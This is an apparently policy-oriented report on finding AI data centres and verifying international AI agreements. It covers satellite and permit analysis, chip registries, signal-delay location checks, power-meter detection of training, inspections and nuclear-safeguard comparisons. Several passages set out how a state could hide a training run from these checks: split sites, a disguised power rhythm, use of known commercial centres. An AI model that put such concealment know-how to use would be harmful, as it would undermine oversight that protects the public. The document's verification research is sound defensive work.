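Permits add details that satellite images lack. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, which gives some indication of the site's planned power. Local governments in the United States often put these documents online, while many other countries publish much less. Foreign analysts can therefore study American sites in more detail than American analysts can study Chinese ones.

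### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI first estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Then it calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

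number of chips = IT power / power per chip, including its share of servers and networking.

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Colossus 1 is a useful guide for the last step, converting IT power into computing capacity. It drew 139 megawatts of IT power when it had 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.4 kilowatts for each. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power and the same hardware would hold about 72,000 H100-equivalents.

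The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of other available figures, and it estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so the errors may be larger for unfamiliar designs. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

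Mistaking the type of chip can do more damage than miscounting fans. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describe two other large sites in northern China. Here they are beside Horinger and Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre:

| Site | Likely chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.8 |
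| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 5.3 |

Horinger and Zhangbei draw almost the same amount of electricity, but Horinger has two and a half times as much computing power. If Zhangbei secretly held the same chips as Colossus 2, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner is known to have, an inference that is least reliable when the owner has smuggled chips.

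Images can also show whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images, and for water vapour above the cooling towers. At Zhangbei in December 2025, snow lay in the openings of some chiller fans, which suggested that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted it.

Thermal images measure heat more directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful features of data centres to be visible at that resolution but leaves the testing to future research. Steelworks and paper mills also give off a lot of heat, so a hot roof alone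 isn't enough to identify an AI cluster.

### How much the database covers

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, it put that share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. It now lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

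Coverage of China is much thinner. In September, Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, showed 86 sites, only three of them in China, and attributed this to the limits of open sources. The three sites, Horinger, Bayin Ulanqab and Zhangbei, together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimates China's total at 4.6 million, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The three sites would be 7 per cent of the 3.6 million at home, or 12 per cent of Epoch AI's lower estimate of China's total, about 2 million at the end of 2025.

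Public researchers have located perhaps a tenth of the AI computing power inside China. Intelligence agencies have surely found more, because they have better satellites and other sources, but they don't publish a figure.

### Where images contradicted the owners

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two sites whose owners had already said a lot about them. One was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in October 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image taken the day before the announcement supported this.

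In April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that it hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame was still nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

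The other site was Colossus 1. The local electricity company had published the locations and capacities of two substations, one of them 150 megawatts. The analyst saw a third in satellite images, about as large as the 150-megawatt one, and inferred that it had a similar capacity. The company's announcements broadly confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts.

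The images of Colossus 1 also exposed a breach of its permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in the spring of 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Elon Musk's January 2026 claim that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt failed a similar check. Epoch AI's image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By late November, Epoch AI's estimate had passed one gigawatt.

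Khazna and Musk both exaggerated their progress at sites whose locations analysts already knew. These cases are good evidence that satellite images can correct exaggerated claims about a known site, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal a site its owner wants to keep secret. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres without knowing where to look.

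### Power use over time

A cluster's visibility depends largely on its power use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would draw 120 megawatts. The Colossus 1 estimate implies 139 megawatts, so 130 megawatts is a reasonable round figure.

But chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. The same amount of computing power would therefore need about 81 megawatts after one year, 32 after three and 12 after five. If algorithms also keep tripling in efficiency every year, the power needed to train a model of a given ability falls 4.8-fold annually:

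| Years from now | Power for the same computing power | Power to train a model of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 81 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 51 MW | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | 32 MW | 1.2 MW |

A project that is visible from space today could have a much less conspicuous successor within two years.

The leading developers, however, are building larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A covert project may need a site on that scale to be the first to cross a capability threshold, and such a site would be very hard to hide. A project that crosses two years later can use a far smaller building. Satellites are therefore more useful for judging whether a foreign country could cross first than whether it will cross by a later date.

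The efficiency gains also depend on having new chips. At Horinger's power use per H100-equivalent, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 210 megawatts, compared with 84 at Colossus 2's rate. Export controls that leave China with less efficient chips therefore make its data centres easier to find, though smuggled Blackwell chips would undo this.

### How small a site analysts can find

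Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size a data centre stops looking unusual. Their answers for a site whose owner makes no effort to hide it are:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a site the size of a shipping container | Very low |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
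| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | High |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | The same on a much larger scale | Very high |

The 10,000-chip site stands out because it has unusually heavy cooling for its size. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Among American commercial buildings, 3 per cent of those up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

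This boundary comes from one public experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better with smaller sites.

A classifier that finds every data centre can still produce many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and chemical plants also use large, steady amounts of electricity. If one hidden AI site were among 2,000 such places, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, analysts would have about 100 false leads as well as the real one. They would need another source, or an inspection, to identify the AI site.

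Electricity records could shorten that list, since most commercial buildings use less power at night and a training cluster doesn't. But a foreign utility would have to hand over the records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the country's airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search a whole country. Intercepting network traffic may not help much, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside the site.

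All the ratings in the table assume no deliberate concealment. If a state is hiding data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites in the bottom two rows either. Each method detects a difference between a data centre and its surroundings, which a state can reduce through its choice of location, building and power supply. The about one million H100-equivalents missing from chip records could also be in such sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends following up satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, but warns that well-hidden data centres, such as underwater ones, could still escape detection.

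Nobody has published a test in which one team hid a cluster and another tried to find it, so the ratings for concealed sites are informed guesses.

### Many small sites

A developer could also split a training run among several data centres. Google trained its early Gemini models this way, over fast links between its own sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a project with 100,000 H100s at 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and a load of about 6 megawatts, which is below the 10-megawatt line. They argue that a government trying to break an agreement could easily afford this, even if it cost 30 per cent more than a single site.

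Splitting the project across twenty sites does give analysts more chances to find it. If each site had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). At 2 per cent per site, it would be 33 per cent. Twenty sites also need more staff, contractors and network connections than one, and any of these could expose the project.

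But each of the 20 sites would look like an ordinary 6-megawatt data centre, of which there are many, and nothing in a satellite image would connect it to the other 19. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for buildings. Chip tracking does little about chips a state already has, however. Running a frontier training job across 20 distant sites is harder than Google's arrangement, because the sites have to keep exchanging results. Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of training to become practical at large scale, but they wrote in November 2024 and were extrapolating mostly from small experiments.

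### Combining several methods

A government wouldn't rely on satellites alone. Suppose that, in a given year, satellite images have a 30 per cent chance of revealing a certain covert project, electricity data 40 per cent, and human sources 50 per cent. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21,

so the chance that at least one detects it is 79 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

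Independence is the weak point. A sponsor that takes secrecy seriously will disguise the building, arrange its own electricity and vet its staff, so a project that defeats one method will probably defeat the others. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless and half are careful:

| Project | Images | Electricity | Human sources | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | 70% | 80% | 97% |
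| Careful | 10% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 50% | 66% |

The average for each method hasn't changed, but the combined chance has dropped from 79 to 66 per cent. For a careful project, probably the kind that worries the government most, it is only 35 per cent.

Waiting another year also helps less than it seems to. The chance of detection over two years is 79 per cent in the mixed case, compared with 96 per cent if the methods were independent, because nearly all the projects that go undetected in the first year are careful ones. Some past covert weapons programmes stayed hidden for years.

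The methods also depend on each other for leads. Epoch AI's researchers looked at Madison County because they had read about it. If a project produces no news, permits or informants, analysts may never order the satellite image that would have revealed it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity data as independent. That assumption is reasonable for a site that nobody is hiding but too optimistic for a covert one.

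The difference affects how much a year without a detection should reassure a government. A government that starts with a 20 per cent belief that a covert project exists should lower it to 5 per cent after such a year if the detection rate is 79 per cent, but only to 8 per cent if the rate is 66 per cent, and to 14 per cent if any such project would certainly be a careful one.

### What happens inside

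Locating a data centre doesn't reveal who uses it. Bayin Ulanqab is the largest of the three Chinese sites, but Epoch AI marks ByteDance as its user only "speculatively". A data centre's user can also change without any visible sign. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take all the computing power of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Colossus 2 serves at least Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* can list these companies because their arrangements are public. A satellite image wouldn't show how they divide the chips.

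Satellite images and measurements of heat and electricity would not show what the chips are doing, because training a model and answering customers' questions can use the same chips, power and cooling. VNET, which operates Bayin Ulanqab, has said that the campus handles training-related work, but the only evidence for this is the company's statement. Spinning fans show that the site is running, but they would look the same whether the work was a commercial chatbot or a military project.

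A government that wants to hide a dangerous training run could therefore use part of a commercial data centre that analysts already know about, instead of a hidden building. Detecting the run would require a source inside the company, or meters and inspectors that the owner has agreed to admit.

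## Declarations, inspections and metering

No country has yet publicly agreed to let another put inspectors or meters in its AI data centres. If one did, the other could try verification, which means checking, with some cooperation from the party being checked, that declarations are true or agreed limits are being kept.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author is Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND, sets out a process in which a state declares its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no large undeclared groups of chips. "Large" means thousands of chips running for several months.

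The effectiveness of an inspection system depends mostly on its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit it. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false report about a declared site, a 90 per cent chance of catching undeclared work there, and a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site. The state will build a hidden site, so the chance of catching it is 30 per cent, and raising the 95 per cent figure to 99 would not change that.

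### Declaring chips and sites

The basic instrument is a chip registry, to which data centre operators would report which AI chips they own, where those chips are, and when any change hands. No international registry exists, but Scher and Thiergart rate one as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could compare these suppliers' production and delivery records with what buyers declare. The records would also settle some disputes about chip counts, such as how many Huawei makes.

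Existing chips are much harder to account for. Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate, and their owners may be hiding them from the Chinese government as well as the US government. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore leave out several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Foreign inspectors who found some of these would have to decide whether the Chinese government had lied or hadn't known. For ambiguous findings like this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests escalating gradually, from requesting clarification, to inspecting one site more closely, to temporarily shutting down the chips.

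American data centres will soon have to report their energy use to the Energy Department (Mint, *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*). The requirement is part of a law that mostly covers pipelines, power lines and environmental reviews. President Trump signed the law on 3 December 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). If the department publishes figures for individual sites, foreign governments could use them to estimate a rough upper limit on how much computing each site does.

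### Confirming the declaration

The simplest check is a visit. Inspectors go to a declared site, pick chips at random from the registry and ask to see them. They don't need to look at many. If a fraction m of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of the missing ones is

1 − (1 − m)^n.

For a site that has declared 100,000 chips, a 95 per cent chance of noticing requires samples of about this size:

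| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 3,000 |

Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips in a day or two, but would struggle to detect a small one. They would use security cameras and seals to monitor the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart say countries could start all this immediately, since the obstacle is political rather than technical. Moving chips into fewer data centres would make the monitoring easier.

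Inspectors can also ask the operator to walk round the site with a camera while they watch remotely. This is cheaper than a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that video is easier to stage.

A chip can also help to prove its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a message that only it should be able to sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent the signal, the chip can be at most 100t kilometres away.

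For example, suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, or 1,500 if the signal somehow travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 1,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. A slow reply is ambiguous because a congested network could also have caused it. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a chip in China.

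These checks are cheap and nearly continuous, but they work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they reveal little about chips on a ship or in a warehouse. IAPS suggests using them as a first filter, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong.

They also depend on how well the chip protects the secret key it signs with. Scher and Thiergart doubted in November 2024 that existing chips were secure enough against a capable state, and thought better ones were at least two years away. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a key. Their method was up to 100 per cent accurate, but only in small tests.

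### Location checks in law and practice

Nvidia has the nearest thing to a working system. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Even if all 100,000 chips were B200s, they would amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

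No American law yet requires location checks, although one is close to passing. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

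The version that a House committee approved in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among methods, including signal checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. This weakness is serious if the department chooses only audits. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signal checks to be the cheapest option.

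The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but its November announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

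The US government has also attached conditions to individual sales. In November 2025, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, if both met security and reporting requirements. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) gives no details of these requirements.

All these arrangements send their reports to Washington, and none covers Huawei's chips. As with satellite images, knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) raises this as one of its objections to the bill.

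### Watching what declared chips do

Inspectors can learn what the chips are doing by accounting for their computing time. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. The operator declares how it used them, and inspectors verify as much as they can. They then assess whether the unverified remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run.

The accounts have to be very thorough. If inspectors verify 95 per cent of the site's chip-hours, 10.8 million remain unverified. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, not far short of the public estimate for GPT-4. This wouldn't matter under an agreement that banned training runs above 10^26 operations, but under a limit of 10^24, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the site's chip-hours.

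Inspectors could verify a declared job by repeating part of it and checking that the result matches. They would do this on a small group of chips that both countries have examined and trust not to leak information. They could also attach devices that record the data passing between chips, or rely on the chips' security features to log what the chips did. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced such features, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says current versions are probably hackable.

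Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical rather than try to detect it. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but wouldn't need to see the operator's code.

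### Detecting training from power use

Power meters are attractive because a foreign inspectorate can own them and doesn't have to trust the operator's chips or staff. Training on many chips also produces a regular cycle in power use. Roughly once a second, all the chips pause their computing to exchange results, and their power use drops by about 30 per cent. Answering customers' questions doesn't produce this cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

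Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm when the operator claims to be serving customers only. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power use. Baker is also the lead author of the six-layer scheme discussed below.

The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, since one slow chip holds up all the others. A detector that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs without drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames. In each frame, it measures how much each of 23 frequencies stands out:

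prominence = ln(power at that frequency / median power in the frame).

It then searches for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

score = (sum of prominences − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of frames.

A drifting rhythm, unlike random noise, produces a bright, fairly smooth path with a high score. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96 per cent of them from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter must take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second.

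The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the training, and the detector coped well with nearly all of them. They then ran the most effective one and a variant of it for a simulated day, 200 times each, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 per cent per run:

| | Most effective of the eight | Variant (hardest case) |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| Detected within 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
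| Detected within 24 hours | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing power needed | 267% | 93% |

In the hardest case, 13 per cent of runs escaped detection for the whole day, and nearly all of these would have escaped however long the meter ran. This is an average over runs with randomly drawn settings, so a violator who knew the detector well could probably escape more often.

The bottom row comes from real training runs, in which the researchers measured how much more computing was needed to reach the same result. If a violator needs 93 per cent more, its 100,000 chips do the work of about 52,000. If the effective scale of training grows 9-fold a year, that delays the violator by between three and four months, and needing 267 per cent more delays it by about seven. But the model in these runs had only 30 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model might respond differently.

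The simulation is the main reason for caution. Kimpson and colleagues cite encouraging earlier experiments on real hardware, in which a fast probe on a processor's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. But a probe on one processor gets a much clearer signal than a meter at the edge of a data centre.

The rhythm the meter detects doesn't always come from training, because some large batches of routine work produce one too. If an agreement allows a site to train small models, the meter will also detect that training, but it won't show how big the models are. The method therefore suits sites that have declared no training at all. Even there, inspectors would need to follow up an alarm by checking the operator's records or repeating some of its work.

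### Searching for undeclared chips

Cooperative instruments work best at declared sites. A hidden site has no meter, and its operator hasn't reported the chips there. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only five include whistleblower protection and only two include tracking suspicious payments.

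Tracking new chips from the factory would greatly help inspectors, who would then have to find only the chips already hidden when the agreement began. An agreement could also allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit an undeclared site at short notice after satellite images, customs data or a tip raises suspicion.

Automation may make whistleblowing less reliable, because a project that uses AI systems in place of engineers has fewer people who could report it. If each person who knows about a hidden project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 500 such people does so is 92 per cent (1 − 0.995^500). With 50 people, it is 22 per cent.

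Rewards can make people more likely to report violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites an American securities case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). Informants would get protection against dismissal and 10 to 30 per cent of the fines, but the bill still needed the House's approval, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

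Because an American law can't protect an engineer in Shanghai who talks to inspectors, an agreement could require regular private interviews with staff at AI companies and chip factories. Talking to an inspector would then be routine and wouldn't single anyone out.

### How much of this is ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the instruments into six layers: security features in chips, devices that tap the data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the rest. Inspections and registries support several of the layers.

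| Instrument | What it needs | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Reports from owners, supplier records | None internationally; could start within a year |
| Inspections, cameras, seals | The host's consent, trained inspectors | Possible now |
| Signal-delay location checks | Secure keys, trusted servers | In commercial use; unproven against a state |
| Activity logs in chips | Much more secure chips | Partial versions exist |
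| Data taps between chips | Jointly vetted devices and trusted clusters | Needs development |
| Power meters | Access to the site's supply | Detection method tested on simulated sites |
| Interviews, whistleblower protection | Legal guarantees, access to staff | Possible now; effectiveness uncertain |

Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical instruments need years of work, but they are more optimistic about whistleblower programmes and interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use but says their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. This more doubtful view seems sounder when only a small, carefully chosen team knows.

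Scher and Thiergart are again more hopeful about devices fitted to existing chips. They estimate that a secure processor in a tamper-proof case would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. That report is more favorable to power meters, which it makes part of a full layer. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying a chip's work by its power use would be difficult when a state is trying to hide that work. The October 2026 experiment supports the more hopeful view of power meters, at least for sites that are supposed to do no training.

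### Nuclear safeguards and the test ban

Two working systems give some idea of what international verification can achieve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from civilian reactors and fuel plants. A separate network of sensors monitors for nuclear explosions under a 1996 test-ban treaty.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Test-ban network |
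|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Missing uranium or plutonium | Tremors, sound waves, radioactive particles and gas |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | An explosion of about 1 kiloton |
| Detection goal | Within 1 month for material ready for a bomb, 3 months for spent fuel, 1 year for low-enriched uranium | Rapid detection anywhere in the world |
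| Size | About 1,300 facilities and 3,000 field visits a year | 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned, about nine-tenths of them working |

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on how much material a bomb takes and how long it would take to make one. An AI agreement could set its own amounts the same way. If it banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the amount to track would be about 32,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete such a run in 90 days. Inspectors would therefore have to notice missing chips in well under three months. The number of sites looks manageable, since there are probably about as many data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide as there are facilities that the IAEA checks.

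But the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium will still apply in ten years, whereas better algorithms could reduce the 32,000-chip threshold to fewer than 4,000 in two. Chips also emit no radiation. Finding bomb-grade uranium in the wrong place is strong evidence of a violation because it has very few legitimate uses, but AI chips have so many that finding a room full of them doesn't show what they are being used for.

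For decades, safeguards concentrated on declared sites, where inspectors used seals, cameras and operating records. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that these safeguards largely missed the secret programme that came to light in Iraq in 1991. The Additional Protocol was created in response. In the roughly 140 countries that have brought it into force, inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. AI inspectors could be given the same right to visit undeclared places, but samples can't show that someone trained a model there.

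Allison and Herzog observe that each big improvement in nuclear detection came after a crisis. If the parties to an AI agreement also learned about undeclared sites after a crisis, they might learn too late, because the sites they need to detect shrink much faster than nuclear ones.

The test-ban network has the better record. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017, including the first, which was well below a kiloton and took place when much of the network was still unbuilt. Proving that an explosion was nuclear is harder. The stations found no radioactive gas from the 2009 test, and gas from the 2013 test took nearly two months to reach them. An on-site inspection could settle such doubts, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and that can't happen until several more countries, including the United States and China, ratify it.

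Distant stations can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. AI training runs produce no such tremor, so the sensors to monitor them would have to be on site. Countries built and ran most of the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They could similarly test power meters in a few volunteers' data centres now, which would also provide the real recordings that Kimpson and colleagues lacked.

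### Objections and replies

Governments may refuse the checks as too intrusive. American officials wouldn't want Chinese inspectors in a data centre that does military work. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. Supporters reply that the checks can be narrow. A signal-delay check reveals only roughly where a chip is, and the Chip Security Act can't be read as requiring a kill switch, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. That may reassure American companies, but it won't do much to reassure Beijing, which would have to trust hardware made by the other side. Jointly designed meters outside the chips would address that worry better.

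Companies fear that inspectors could steal a model's parameters, which are valuable and easy to copy. The proposed solution is a sealed computer whose program both sides have read in advance. The company puts in its model, the inspectors put in their test, and the computer outputs only "pass" or "fail". UK AISI has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. These features would need to be much stronger to withstand a hostile intelligence agency.

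The hardest objection to answer is that algorithms, unlike chips, cannot be counted. Even if an agreement limited every chip in the world, a better training method would let developers cross a capability threshold within the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no fixed limit on computing power can remain effective indefinitely. It proposes using verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. If governments need more time, they could also restrict chip production and perhaps the largest experiments with new algorithms, though this would considerably hinder legitimate research.

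An agreement between the United States and China would also not cover chips in other countries. A Chinese company that rents a data centre in Malaysia would escape inspection unless Malaysia joined too. Export controls give Washington some influence over such countries, because it can require them to admit inspectors as a condition of buying chips, much as it required G42 and Humain to report.

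## Past estimates of foreign programmes and why they erred

Where no agreement lets inspectors in, a government can only estimate what a foreign country is building. American agencies have made such estimates of nuclear, missile and biological programmes since the 1940s, and archives, defectors and inspectors have since revealed what the other side was really doing. Five of the worst errors are:

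| Subject | American estimate | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948: most probably mid-1953 | First test on 29 August 1949 | Almost four years too late |
| Soviet long-range missiles | February 1960: 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | About four to six | At least 20-fold too high |
| Soviet biological weapons | Early 1980s: a suspected programme of unknown size | Tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites | Scale missed for about 16 years |
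| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 1983: no identifiable programme | A secret enrichment effort, a few years from a bomb by 1991 | Programme missed |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | October 2002: a bomb probably by 2007 to 2009 | Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 | No programme existed |

### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

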